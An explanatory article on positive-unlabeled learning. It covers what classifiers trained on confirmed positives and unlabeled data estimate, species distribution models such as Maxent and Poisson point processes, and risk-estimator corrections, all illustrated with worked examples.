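# What a classifier learns from confirmed positives and unlabeled data

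## What does it mean to train on confirmed positives and unlabeled data?

Positive-unlabeled learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a classifier on two sets of cases. The first set contains only confirmed members of the class of interest, such as patients with a diagnosed disease or places where a naturalist has seen a certain bird. Nobody has checked the cases in the second set, which includes both members and non-members of the class. Unlike ordinary training, positive-unlabeled learning uses no confirmed negatives. Econometricians, ecologists and computer scientists each met this problem in their own data, and for a long time they worked on it under different names.

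### Classifiers, scores and losses

A classifier is a rule that gives each case a numerical score based on its features, which are measured attributes such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the words in an email. We write x for the full list of features and f(x) for the score, which is higher when the case looks more like the class of interest. Some classifiers scale the score to lie between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as an estimated probability. The user picks a cut-off and treats every case above it as positive. Two cases with identical features get the same score, even if they differ in ways that nobody measured.

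Training is a search through a large family of possible rules for the one with the lowest average loss. A loss is a penalty that depends on the score and on the right answer. Under the common logarithmic loss, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 if the case is positive and about 2.30 if it is negative, so confident mistakes are expensive. A plain count of mistakes might seem the more natural penalty, but it moves in jumps as the rule changes and is hard to minimize, which is why programmers use a smoother stand-in. The average loss over the whole population is the risk, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, write as

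R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where ℓ is the loss, E stands for the average and y is the true class. For the cases in the unlabeled pool nobody knows y, so nobody can compute this average directly from the training data.

### What the label records

The standard notation comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They describe each case by a triple (x, y, s). The true class y is 1 if the case really is positive and 0 if it is not. The label s is 1 if someone recorded the case as positive and 0 otherwise. The training file holds x and s but not y. One rule ties the two together:

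P(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0.

Nobody records a negative as positive, so every example labeled 1 is a true positive. An example labeled 0 may be a negative or a positive that nobody checked.

A missing label may also belong to a case that someone checked. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, give the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. A patient who tested negative last week then looks the same in the file as one who has not seen a doctor in ten years. The rule that no negative is labeled positive is an idealization, since doctors misdiagnose and amateur naturalists mistake one species for another.

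Three quantities describe how the labels relate to the truth. The class prior π = P(y = 1) is the share of the population that is truly positive. The labeling probability e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x), also called the propensity score, is the chance that a true positive with features x ends up in the record. In the hospital example, it is the chance that a doctor tests such a patient, multiplied by the chance that the hospital then stores the result. The label frequency c = P(s = 1 | y = 1) is the share of all true positives that are in the record, which equals the average of e(x) over the true positives.

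When the labels come from within a single population sample, c and π are linked. Because negatives never carry a label, every recorded case is a true positive, and so

P(s = 1) = P(s = 1 | y = 1) · P(y = 1) = cπ, which gives c = P(s = 1)/π.

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients and 300 of them have diabetes on file. Then P(s = 1) is 0.03, which can be calculated directly from the records. If 5% of the patients really have diabetes, there are 500 true positives and the label frequency c is 0.6. If 10% have it, there are 1,000 and c is 0.3. The 300 recorded diagnoses are consistent with both. The label frequency is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the chance of a recorded diagnosis varies among diabetics. With 500 true positives, c would be 0.6 if every diabetic had a 60% chance, but also if half of them came for yearly check-ups and had a 90% chance while the other half didn't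 come and had a 30% chance.

Those two versions of the clinic correspond to the two assumptions behind most of the theory. Under SCAR, "selected completely at random", every true positive has the same chance of entering the record, so e(x) = c. Under SAR, "selected at random", that chance depends only on the observed features x. The clinic with uneven check-ups violates SCAR, but it satisfies SAR if the file shows who attends check-ups and nothing else affects who gets a diagnosis. Elkan and Noto named SCAR, and Bekker and Davis introduced SAR as a weaker alternative. Both names are modeled on statisticians' terms for missing data. Despite the words "at random", SAR allows the recording to follow a strong pattern. Many methods for recovering the true class rely on SCAR, while those that rely on SAR also need a known or estimated e(x).

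### One sample or two

SCAR and SAR are assumptions about which positives get labeled. Researchers also distinguish two settings based on where the unlabeled pool comes from.

In the one-sample setting, the confirmed positives and the pool come from the same sample of the population. For example, a mail provider might take all the messages that arrived in one month. The messages that users reported as spam are the confirmed positives, and the rest are the pool.

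In the two-sample setting, also called "case-control", the two sets come from separate samples. A security company might gather known spam from decoy addresses that exist only to attract it, then draw a random, unlabeled sample of ordinary mail traffic. The traffic sample is the pool, and it represents the whole population, including spam.

The difference matters for what the pool contains. In the one-sample setting the reported messages have left the pool, so it holds fewer positives than the population does. Wang and colleagues give the share as

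(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ).

If 40% of the month's mail is spam and users report half of it, spam makes up 25% of the remaining, unlabeled mail. In the two-sample setting, it would make up 40% of the unlabeled mail. An algorithm whose loss uses the wrong figure minimizes the wrong average. Wang and colleagues found that methods designed for two samples lost significant accuracy on one-sample data unless they were adjusted. They also point out that many published comparisons had tested both kinds of method only on one-sample data.

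The settings also differ in what can be learned from the sizes of the two sets. At the mail provider, the fraction of messages with a report depends on the users and their mail. At the security company, the fraction with a label depends on how much spam the staff chose to collect. If they combine 1,000 decoy messages with 10,000 messages of ordinary traffic, 4,000 of which are spam, one fifth of the spam in the combined file carries a label. If they add another 1,000 decoy messages, the fraction rises to one third, though nothing about the mail has changed. The formula c = P(s = 1)/π therefore describes the population only in the one-sample setting. Elkan and Noto note that this setting provides strictly more information.

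Wang and colleagues assume SCAR in their definitions of both settings, as is common in the literature, but the assumption can fail in either one. For example, decoy addresses may attract only the crudest spam, and users may report insulting messages more readily than dull ones.

### Why such data are common

Most records are made when something happens, such as a diagnosis or a click. When no such event occurs, usually nothing is recorded, and the reasons vary. A reader who did not click on an article may have found it uninteresting or may not have scrolled far enough to see it. A social network post with no abuse reports may be harmless, or it may have reached only people who approved of it. A patient with no diagnosis may be healthy or may have an undiagnosed illness. Bekker and Davis single out diabetes as a disease that often goes unnoticed.

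In other fields, nobody collects negatives because the idea of a negative is odd. Elkan and Noto worked with TCDB, a specialized database of more than 4,000 proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. A biologist asked for examples of proteins that do not belong there can only answer "all other proteins". So Elkan and Noto drew 4,906 records from SwissProt, a general protein database, leaving out those already in TCDB. An earlier manual check had found that 348 of these, about 7%, did belong in TCDB. Labeling all 4,906 as negative would have mislabeled those 348, which were the proteins the classifier was supposed to find.

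A deliberate search for negatives can fill the gap, but it costs money and expert time.

### Species distribution models

Ecologists have long faced the same difficulty. A species distribution model relates records of where a species occurs, or how abundant it is, to the environmental or spatial characteristics of those places (Elith and Leathwick, 2009, *Species Distribution Models*). Conservation planners use these models to choose reserves, and land managers to anticipate where an invasive species might spread.

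In a typical application, the modeler divides a region into grid cells and looks up the climate and terrain of each one to use as features. The modeler then marks the cells where someone has seen the species, fits a model that separates them from the rest of the region, and computes a score for every cell, including those that no one has visited. Coloring the cells by score produces a map. *Statistical learning for species distribution models in ecological studies* (Komori, Saigusa and Eguchi, 2023) illustrates the procedure with *Bradypus variegatus*, a three-toed sloth, using 116 sightings, a grid of 5,171 cells and eight climate variables, including mean annual temperature and total annual rainfall. If a model uses only environmental features, as this one does, two cells with the same feature values get the same score, even if they are on opposite sides of a continent.

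The sloth data don't record places where someone looked for the animal and did not find it. Ecologists call such data presence-only. Komori and colleagues explain that most species records come from incidental observation. These records include museum and herbarium specimens and databases where people report chance sightings. In a planned survey, by contrast, a trained surveyor might spend an hour in a one-kilometer square and write down whether the species was there. The surveyor may miss an animal that is hiding, but a recorded absence still shows that someone looked.

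Surveys of this kind are much rarer than incidental records. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which pools records from institutions and volunteers, passed one billion records on 4 July 2018, according to its *Big data for biodiversity* (2018). *A global, taxon-stratified, high-resolution sampling-effort dataset from GBIF* (2026), a set of maps showing where observers have been active, used about three billion. Training on sightings alone remains current practice at the largest scales. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark covering 5,771 species, compares only methods that can train this way.

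Ecologists can fit a model without absences by comparing the sightings with background points, which are places drawn from the whole region. These points are the unlabeled data, and some of them lie in cells where the species lives. Sightings also cluster where people go, which Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013) call observer bias in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*. In the notation above, e(x) is higher near a road than in a remote swamp.

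Some of the ecologists whom Elith and Leathwick review think recorded absences would make predictions more robust, while others object that a species may be absent from a suitable place because it has never reached it. Part of this dispute is about what y stands for. If y = 1 means "the species lives here", a reliable absence is evidence of a negative, but if it means "the species could live here", the same site may be a positive. The modeler has to decide which the map should show, since a list of sightings is compatible with either.

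### Three separate origins

The econometric research grew out of the case-control study, in which a researcher compares people who have a condition (the cases) with people who do not (the controls). Epidemiologists had used the design since the 1920s, and it became famous in 1950 through studies that linked cigarette smoking to lung cancer. It is useful when a condition is rare, because a random sample of the population would contain hardly any cases. In *Case-Control Studies with Contaminated Controls*, Imbens and Lancaster (1993) studied the situation where the control group is a random sample of everybody, cases included. A researcher might compare people known to be in the labor force with a general sample from another source that has no data on work. Imbens and Lancaster took the term "contaminated controls" from a 1984 paper by Heckman and Robb.

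If the controls are clean and the logistic regression model is correct, a researcher can fit the model as if the data were a random sample, and only the constant term will be wrong. Imbens and Lancaster showed that fitting the model this way with contaminated controls would also make the estimated effects of the features wrong. The journal version of their paper is *Case-control studies with contaminated controls* (Lancaster and Imbens, 1996).

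Some of the earliest numerical models in ecology used no comparison points. Ecologists drew a box around the conditions in which people had found a species, say 10 to 18 degrees and more than 800 millimeters of rain, and marked every place whose conditions fell inside it as suitable. Regression models came into use alongside digital maps of climate and terrain in the 1980s. By the time Elith and Leathwick wrote their review, contrasting sightings with background points had become common, but ecologists still disagreed about what the points were. Some regarded them as a sample of the available environment, and others as implied absences, which is why they are also called "pseudo-absences".

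Computer scientists were the last to study this problem. Elkan and Noto credit a 1998 paper by Denis with first making the SCAR assumption explicit, and the name "positive-unlabeled learning" appeared in the early 2000s. Much of the early work dealt with text, such as finding more web pages like the ones a user had bookmarked. In 2008 Elkan and Noto added the variable s, which let them express the difference between being positive and being recorded as positive. They also noted that Ward and colleagues had studied the two-sample version of the problem in an ecology paper then in press, and that "background sample", "contaminated controls" and "pseudo-absences" were all names for the unlabeled pool in that version.

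## What does the trained classifier estimate?

A classifier trained to separate confirmed positives from an unlabeled pool estimates the probability that a case is labeled, which differs from the probability that it is positive. If the classifier is trained with logarithmic loss, a short calculation gives the exact relation between the two probabilities.

### The product formula

In the one-sample setting, take all the cases that share the same features x, and therefore the same score f. If a fraction q of them carry a label, their average loss is

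L(f) = −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve, −q/f + (1 − q)/(1 − f), is zero at f = q, where the loss is lowest. The best score for the group is therefore the fraction of its members that are labeled. As the data grow, this fraction approaches P(s = 1 | x), and so does the trained score if the family of rules is flexible enough and the search finds the minimum.

The probability of a label splits into a part for positives and a part for negatives:

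P(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · P(y = 1 | x) + 0 · P(y = 0 | x).

For positives, the chance of a label is the labeling probability e(x). For negatives it is zero, because nobody records a negative as positive. That leaves

P(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · P(y = 1 | x).

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) give the same proof in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*. The proof requires neither SCAR nor SAR, because e(x) is the average chance of being recorded among the true positives with features x, whatever determines which positives are recorded.

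Since e(x) is at most 1, a fully trained classifier's score never exceeds the true probability. If the score is 0.04, the true probability could be anything from 0.04 to 1. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) that a case may lack a label because it is unlikely to be positive or because positives of its kind are rarely labeled. Kumagai and colleagues mention public blocklists of malicious internet activity, which tend to contain widely known types. A classifier trained on such a list would give an obscure attack a low score even if its features left no doubt that it was malicious.

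### Four kinds of map cell

Suppose a region has 4,000 map cells: 1,000 wetland cells beside roads, 1,000 wetland cells away from roads, 1,000 dry cells beside roads, and 1,000 dry cells away from roads. A species lives in 80% of the wetland cells and 20% of the dry cells, whether or not there is a road nearby. Observers have recorded it in 50% of the occupied cells beside roads and in 5% of the occupied cells away from them.

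| Kind of cell | Cells | Occupied | Recorded | Chance of presence | e(x) | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside wetland | 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Roadside dry | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Remote wetland | 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Remote dry | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The species is four times as likely to be present in wetland as on dry land, but where it is present, it is ten times as likely to be recorded near a road. The classifier's score depends only on the product of these two probabilities, so it ranks roadside dry land above remote wetland. It ranks cells correctly when they are equally close to a road.

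The mistake would matter to a planner who could protect only 2,000 cells. Choosing the cells with the highest scores would protect all the roadside land, which has 1,000 occupied cells, even though the wetlands have 1,600.

A larger map with the same percentages would produce the same four scores. Better optimization would not help either, because the low score for remote wetland produces a lower loss. The average loss per cell is 0.17 if those cells score 0.04, compared with 1.55 if they score 0.80, their true chance of presence.

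The scores also don't show which factor is responsible for them. In *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), a paper on predicting patient outcomes, the likelihood of the labels contains e(x) and P(y = 1 | x) only as a product, so swapping the two leaves it unchanged. On the map, the swap would describe a species that lives in half of the roadside cells and 5% of the remote ones. Observers would record it in 80% of the occupied wetland cells and 20% of the occupied dry cells. On average, this roadside species would produce the same records as the wetland species in the table.

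### Separate samples and the density ratio

In the two-sample setting, the modeler collects n₁ confirmed positives and, separately, n₀ cases for the pool. Write p(x | s = 1) for the frequency of the features x among the confirmed positives, and p(x) for their frequency in the pool. The training file then contains, on average, n₁ · p(x | s = 1) confirmed positives and n₀ · p(x) pool cases with those features. The best score is again the fraction of them that carry a label, which comes to

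f(x) = n₁ r(x) / (n₁ r(x) + n₀), with r(x) = p(x | s = 1) / p(x).

The density ratio r(x) is how common a kind of case is among the confirmed positives, divided by how common it is in the pool. The score increases with r(x), so both rank the cases in the same order.

If the pool is a random sample of the population, the density ratio contains the same product as before. Kumagai and colleagues show that the confirmed positives are a distorted sample of all positives, with

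p(x | s = 1) = (e(x) / c) · p(x | y = 1).

By Bayes' rule, p(x | y = 1) equals P(y = 1 | x) · p(x) / π. Substituting this and dividing by p(x) gives

r(x) = e(x) · P(y = 1 | x) / (cπ).

The divisor cπ is the same for every case, so it doesn't affect the ranking. On the map, roadside wetland has 73% of the 550 records but only 25% of the cells, so its density ratio is 2.9. The ratio is 0.73 for roadside dry land, 0.29 for remote wetland and 0.07 for remote dry land.

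The score also depends on the size of the pool. Roadside wetland scores 0.74 if the modeler contrasts the 550 records with 550 randomly drawn cells, but 0.23 with 5,500 random cells. Neither score is the probability that the species is present, or even that someone has recorded it.

The make-up of the pool matters even more, because it can change the ranking. Doubling the share of roadside wetland in the pool would halve the density ratio for roadside wetland, even if the species and its observers stayed the same. Some methods correct for observer bias by choosing the pool to account for this effect. Some filters that select text for training language models also rank by a density ratio.

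### Maximum entropy

Ecologists arrived at the same quantity through methods that at first seem unrelated to classification. The best known is Maxent (maximum entropy), which Phillips, Dudík and Schapire introduced in 2004. It treats the sightings as random draws from a probability distribution over the cells of a region. The probability that the next sighting is in cell i is p(i), and these probabilities add up to 1.

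Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i).

Entropy is highest when every cell has the same probability, as would happen if neither the species nor its observers favored any part of the landscape. Maxent selects the most even distribution under which the average of each feature equals its average at the sightings. If the mean annual rainfall at the recorded sites is 900 millimeters, the mean under the distribution must also be 900 millimeters. *The MIAmaxent R package*, a paper on software for fitting these models, describes the goal as a distribution that is "maximally uniform in space" under those constraints.

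Komori and colleagues work out the solution with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to maximize a quantity under constraints. Each feature gets one multiplier, and the distribution must have the form

p(i) = exp(β · x(i)) / Z.

Here β · x(i) is the sum of cell i's features, each multiplied by its weight in β, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ecologists call the weights slopes.

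Two features, "wetland" and "roadside", each 1 or 0, distinguish the four kinds of cell. Of the 550 records, 80% are in wetland and 91% are beside a road. The most even distribution with these two averages makes a wetland cell four times as probable as a dry one, and a roadside cell ten times as probable as a remote one. The probabilities of the four kinds are therefore in the proportions 40 : 10 : 4 : 1, the same as the classifier's scores.

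The Maxent software also adds squares, products and step functions of the original features, and it penalizes large slopes to reduce overfitting.

### The Poisson point process

A Poisson point process is a model of points scattered at random over an area. Its intensity λ(z) is the expected number of points per unit of area around the location z. To simulate the process, one draws the total number of points from a Poisson distribution, then places each point independently, with locations of high intensity more likely. Warton and Shepherd (2010), in *Poisson Point Process Models Solve the "Pseudo-Absence Problem" for Presence-Only Data*, proposed this model for sightings, with

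ln λ(z) = α + β · x(z).

The modeler chooses the intercept α and the slopes β that maximize the log-likelihood, which is, apart from a constant,

Σ ln λ(zᵢ) − ∫ λ(z) dz.

The sum runs over the sightings and rewards a high intensity where people saw the species. The integral covers the whole region and penalizes a high intensity anywhere. The modeler estimates the integral by evaluating λ at many background points and adding up the results.

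Background points here only help to approximate an integral, so they need not be places where the species is absent. For the same reason, Warton and Shepherd recommend adding points until the likelihood stops changing.

The Poisson process and Maxent give the same slopes. *Finite-Sample Equivalence in Statistical Models for Presence-Only Data* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) proves this by first finding the best α for any given slopes β, which makes the integral of λ equal the number of sightings. Substituting this α into the likelihood leaves the function of β that Maxent maximizes. The fitted intensity is therefore the Maxent distribution multiplied by the number of sightings. On the example map, Maxent gives each roadside wetland cell a probability of about 0.00073, and multiplying by the 550 sightings gives 0.40 sightings per cell.

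The result holds for any set of sightings and background points, however small, as long as both methods use the same ones. It also holds with a penalty on the slopes, if the intercept is not penalized. Any other adjustable function of the features can replace the weighted sum β · x, so the method also works with more flexible models. *Applying the maximum entropy principle to neural networks enhances multi-species distribution models* (2024) replaces the sum with a neural network.

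### Logistic regression against background points

Many ecologists ran a logistic regression with sightings coded 1 and background points coded 0. Logistic regression models the log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), as a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept. In the two-sample formula, the odds f/(1 − f) equal (n₁/n₀) · r(x). If the Poisson model is correct and the background points are a random sample of the region, r(x) is proportional to exp(β · x). The log-odds then have the same slopes β as the Poisson model, and n₀ affects only the intercept.

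Warton and Shepherd proved a stronger result, which doesn't require the Poisson model to be correct. If the sightings are held fixed and the number of background points grows, either on a regular grid or at random, the slopes from logistic regression converge to those of the Poisson process fitted to the same sightings. The intercept falls without limit, so every fitted probability shrinks toward zero.

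One example uses 721 records of the tree *Angophora costata*, reported by park rangers in a region of about 86,000 square kilometers near Sydney. With a background point every kilometer, 86,227 in all, most estimates from the two methods differed by less than 1%. With 1,000 random background points, a typical number at the time, logistic regression did much worse. One coefficient for minimum temperature was −9.91 instead of −16.2, and the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty from sampling, were 30–80% larger.

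The fitted probabilities were even less stable. When the grid spacing shrank from two kilometers to 500 meters, the number of background points rose by a factor of 16 and the probability at each place fell by the same factor. The Poisson intensity barely changed, staying between 0.05 and 0.2 records per square kilometer in the tree's best areas.

Fithian and Hastie studied logistic regression with smaller background samples. If the Poisson model is correct, the estimated slopes still approach the right values as the data grow, whatever the ratio of sightings to background points. If the model is wrong, as it nearly always is in practice, the estimated slopes depend on that ratio even with unlimited data.

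In one simulation, a species consists of two subspecies. One makes up 95% of the population and prefers high values of a single feature, while the other prefers low values. Fitting a Poisson process model gives a slope of 1.325. Logistic regression with equal numbers of sightings and background points gives about 1.04. Neither is the true slope, since no single slope describes both subspecies. But the logistic regression estimate changes with the number of background points, which is chosen for convenience, so it is hard to interpret.

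The discrepancy arises because a probability cannot exceed 1. Where the fitted probability is close to 1, a rise in the log-odds hardly changes it. Logistic regression measures error on the probability scale, so its fit depends little on how steeply the log-odds rise in the best habitat. With a very large background sample, every probability is small and the limit has no effect.

Fithian and Hastie's remedy, infinitely weighted logistic regression, gives each background point a large weight W in the loss, as if the file contained W copies of it. They prove that as W grows without limit, the slopes converge to those of the Poisson process, and hence of Maxent, for the same finite set of points. In practice, they suggest raising W until the largest fitted probability is below about 0.001.

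The weights remove the dependence on the ratio, but an estimate based on few background points is still noisy because the weights add no information about the landscape. The method is convenient because ordinary software for logistic regression, boosted trees and similar classifiers can fit a Poisson process. Ecologists use it routinely. *Geographic range estimates and environmental requirements for the harpy eagle* reports a Maxent model fitted in this way with 10,000 background points.

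The three methods' slopes are mathematically equivalent, but that doesn't guarantee that the slopes describe the species. All three methods would rank roadside dry land above remote wetland.

### Relative intensity

The Poisson process makes it easier to see what the sightings leave open. Fithian and Hastie distinguish the occurrences of a species, meaning all the individuals in the region, from the sightings that people report. If people report each individual independently, then at every location

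sightings per km² = individuals per km² × chance that someone reports an individual.

This is the product formula again, with an intensity in place of a probability. We can estimate only the left-hand side from the data. Fithian and Hastie show a map of koala sightings clustered near roads and cities, probably because of observer bias.

Even if the chance of a report were the same everywhere, we would not know what it was. Suppose a district has 0.4 sightings per square kilometer. If people report one individual in ten, there are 4 individuals per square kilometer, and if they report one in a hundred, there are 40. A neighboring district with 0.1 sightings per square kilometer has a quarter as many individuals in either case. This ratio of individuals in one place to individuals in another is the relative intensity. Where the chance of a report varies, the model gives only the relative intensity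 of sightings. On the example map, roadside dry land has 2.5 times as many sightings as remote wetland but a quarter as many occupied cells.

A probability of presence requires two further pieces of information. One is the absolute number of individuals per square kilometer, which sightings alone cannot supply. The other is the size of the area in question. Under the Poisson model, the chance of finding at least one individual in an area A is

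1 − exp(−λA),

where λ now stands for individuals per unit of area. With one individual per two square kilometers on average, the chance is 39% for a one-kilometer square, 86% for a two-kilometer square and 0.5% for a hectare.

Surveys that record absences also need a stated area. Fithian and Hastie discuss a Swiss map of the willow tit, a small woodland bird, that shows the probability of "occurrence". In the underlying study, "occurrence" meant at least one bird on a survey path through a one-kilometer square. Larger squares would have given higher probabilities for the same birds. If a method could estimate the probability of presence from sightings without a stated area, it would have to predict the same value for a hectare and for a whole valley.

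The ratio of two intensities also differs from the ratio of the corresponding chances. In the example above, doubling the intensity raises the chance from 39% to 63% for a one-kilometer square, and from 86% to 98% for a two-kilometer square.

Published maps can obscure this, because many of them run from 0 to 1. The harpy eagle study converts its fitted values to that range with a formula of the same form as 1 − exp(−λA), and presents the result as an index of suitability. The sightings cannot determine the scale of such an index, so the software sets it by convention, and a value of 0.8 does not mean that eagles live in 80% of the places with that value.

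## Can the truth be recovered if the confirmed positives are a fair sample?

Under SCAR, every true positive has the same chance c of entering the record, so the confirmed positives are a fair sample of all positives. The product formula then becomes

P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x).

A classifier trained to predict the label ranks the cases correctly, and its scores differ from the true probabilities only by the factor c. Dividing the scores by c recovers the true probabilities. But c can't be determined from the training data alone, and most of the difficulty under SCAR comes from not knowing it.

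### Dividing by the label frequency

Elkan and Noto turned the formula into a method that trains a classifier on the labels as if they were the true classes, then divides every score by c.

Suppose observers had recorded the species on the example map in 27.5% of its occupied cells everywhere, both beside roads and away from them. They would still have 550 records, with 440 in wetland and 110 on dry land. The classifier would give every wetland cell a score of 0.22 and every dry cell a score of 0.055. Dividing these scores by 0.275 gives 0.80 and 0.20, the true chances of presence.

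Dividing the scores by c doesn't change their order, so a planner who only wants the 2,000 best cells can skip that step. But marking every cell with at least a 50% chance of presence requires knowing c, because the right cut-off for the raw score is 0.5 × 0.275, or about 0.14. With a cut-off of 0.5, the map would show no occupied cells, since no accurate raw score can exceed c.

In the two-sample setting, the density ratio under SCAR is P(y = 1 | x)/π, so multiplying it by π gives P(y = 1 | x). Wetland has 80% of the records and 50% of the cells, so its ratio is 1.6. With π = 0.5, its probability is 0.80.

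Elkan and Noto also proposed a second method, which trains a new classifier on weighted data. It enters each unlabeled case twice, once as a positive with weight w and once as a negative with weight 1 − w, where w is the chance that an unlabeled case with those features is positive. If the first classifier gave the case a score of f, then

w = f(1 − c) / (c(1 − f)).

For wetland cells without a record, w is 0.74. This agrees with a direct count, since the species lives in 1,160 of these 1,560 cells.

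Elkan and Noto tested both methods on their protein data, using support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the true members and raises few false alarms. A classifier trained on the true classes scored 0.947. Dividing by c gave 0.931, and the weighted data gave 0.942. The best earlier method, which searched for suitable penalties by trial and error, scored 0.928 and took several hundred times as long. If a biologist tolerated 100 false alarms, the earlier method would miss 9.6% of the true members and the weighted method would miss 7.6%.

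In this test, the estimates of c were within 0.15% of 0.876, the value calculated from the true classes. But the two kinds of protein were very easy to tell apart, with an AUC of about 0.99. When the classes overlap more, the same method can give very inaccurate estimates of c.

### Estimating the risk without negatives

Another approach changes the quantity that training minimizes. The goal is still a low risk R(f), which splits by class into

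R(f) = π · E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + (1 − π) · E_N[ℓ(f, −1)].

Here E_P is the average over true positives and E_N is the average over true negatives. The loss is ℓ(f, +1) when the true class is positive and ℓ(f, −1) when it is negative. Researchers in this area usually write the negative class as −1 instead of 0.

Under SCAR, the confirmed positives provide an estimate of the first average. No sample of negatives is available for the second. But in the two-sample setting the pool represents the whole population, so its average loss, E_U, is a mixture of the two classes:

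E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] = π · E_P[ℓ(f, −1)] + (1 − π) · E_N[ℓ(f, −1)].

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the risk gives

R(f) = π · E_P[ℓ(f, +1) − ℓ(f, −1)] + E_U[ℓ(f, −1)].

Everything on the right except π is now an average over data that the modeler has.

The example map shows how to estimate a rule's error rate without confirming that any cell is empty. Take the rule that marks all wetland as occupied and all dry land as empty. It marks 50% of the pool as occupied. It also marks 80% of the confirmed positives as occupied, and since positives make up half the region, correctly marked positives should account for 40% of the region. The remaining 10% must be false alarms. The rule also misses 20% of the positives, which is another 10% of the region, so its estimated error rate is 20%. This matches the true error rate, since 400 wetland cells are empty and 400 dry cells are occupied,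 out of 4,000.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) credits the general form of this estimator to a 2015 paper by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama. The estimator is unbiased, so for any fixed rule, its estimates from repeated samples average out to the true risk.

In the one-sample setting, the recorded positives have left the pool and the formula needs an adjustment. Wang and colleagues derive the corrected version,

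R(f) = π · E_P[ℓ(f, +1) − (1 − c) · ℓ(f, −1)] + (1 − cπ) · E_R[ℓ(f, −1)],

where E_R is the average over the cases that remain unlabeled. Putting a copy of each confirmed positive back into the pool has the same effect, because the pool then represents the whole population again.

A lack of negatives need not be a handicap. Kiryo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for models of limited flexibility, learning from n₁ positives and n₀ unlabeled cases is likely to beat learning from the same positives and m true negatives when

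π/√n₁ + 1/√n₀ < (1 − π)/√m.

With 1,000 positives, a million unlabeled cases and π = 0.5, the condition holds for any m up to about 880. A million unlabeled cases often cost less than a few hundred negatives.

### When the estimated risk falls below zero

The estimator is unbiased for a rule chosen in advance, but training selects the rule with the lowest estimate on the training data, and with a very flexible model the result can be absurd.

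The trouble comes from the part of the formula that stands in for the negatives,

E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − π · E_P[ℓ(f, −1)].

In the whole population, this difference equals the negatives' share of the risk, which cannot be less than zero. In a training file, the two averages come from different cases, so the difference can fall below zero. Suppose a neural network memorizes the file, marking every confirmed positive and nothing in the pool. With π = 0.5, and counting mistakes, the first average is 0 and the second is 1, so the difference is 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Because the network misses no confirmed positives, its estimated error rate is also −0.5, or −50%. If it marks no new cases either, its true error rate is 50%.

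With logarithmic loss, the estimate has no lower limit, because ℓ(f, +1) − ℓ(f, −1) equals minus the log-odds of the score. A network can keep lowering the estimate by raising its scores for the confirmed positives, as long as it keeps its scores for the unlabeled pool low.

Kiryo and colleagues put a floor under the negative part:

π · E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + max{0, E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − π · E_P[ℓ(f, −1)]}.

Their algorithm calculates the negative part for each small batch of data. If that part is zero or more, the algorithm takes an ordinary training step. If it is below zero, the algorithm takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorization.

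Replacing negative values with zero can only raise the estimate, so the new estimator is no longer unbiased and is somewhat too high on average. Kiryo and colleagues prove that for a fixed rule this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, provided the rule's true loss on negatives is above zero.

In one demonstration, a network was trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 confirmed even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. With the unbiased estimator, the risk on the training data fell below zero while performance on new images got worse. The version with the floor ended with a lower risk on new images than either the unbiased version or an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. In larger experiments with 1,000 positives, the unbiased version overfitted on all four datasets. On three of them, the version with the floor did better than an ordinary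 classifier trained with a few hundred negatives, and on the fourth it did about as well. Simple linear models rarely have this problem, so they don't need the floor.

All of these experiments used the true π. Kiryo and colleagues also tried values up to 20% too low or too high, and the low values did more harm. On a set of small photographs, with vehicles as positives and animals as negatives, a π 20% too high produced the best classifier. They suggest that a larger π counteracts overfitting because it makes the floor take effect more often. A modeler who tunes π for the best classifier may therefore choose a value that differs from the true prevalence.

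### Picking out reliable negatives

An older family of methods picks out the unlabeled cases that least resemble the confirmed positives and treats them as "reliable negatives". These methods then train an ordinary classifier to separate the confirmed positives from the reliable negatives. Many repeat the process, using the new classifier to find more negatives.

The spy technique is one way to do the first step. The modeler hides some of the confirmed positives in the pool and trains a classifier to separate the rest from the pool. The hidden positives, or spies, show how low a true positive can score. The modeler then treats any unlabeled case that scores below all the spies as a reliable negative.

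This technique works well if the classes barely overlap, as with documents on two unrelated topics, which share few distinctive words. It fails on the example map because about a fifth of the spies would be in dry cells, which have the lowest score, so no cell scores low enough to count as a reliable negative. It would find some reliable negatives if the region also had a desert where the species never lives.

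A modeler might relax the rule and treat all 1,890 dry cells without a record as negatives. The second classifier would then train on 440 wetland positives and no wetland negatives, so it would give all wetland a score of 1. Dry land would get 110/2,000, or 0.055, the same score as before. The 400 empty wetland cells would have no influence on the result.

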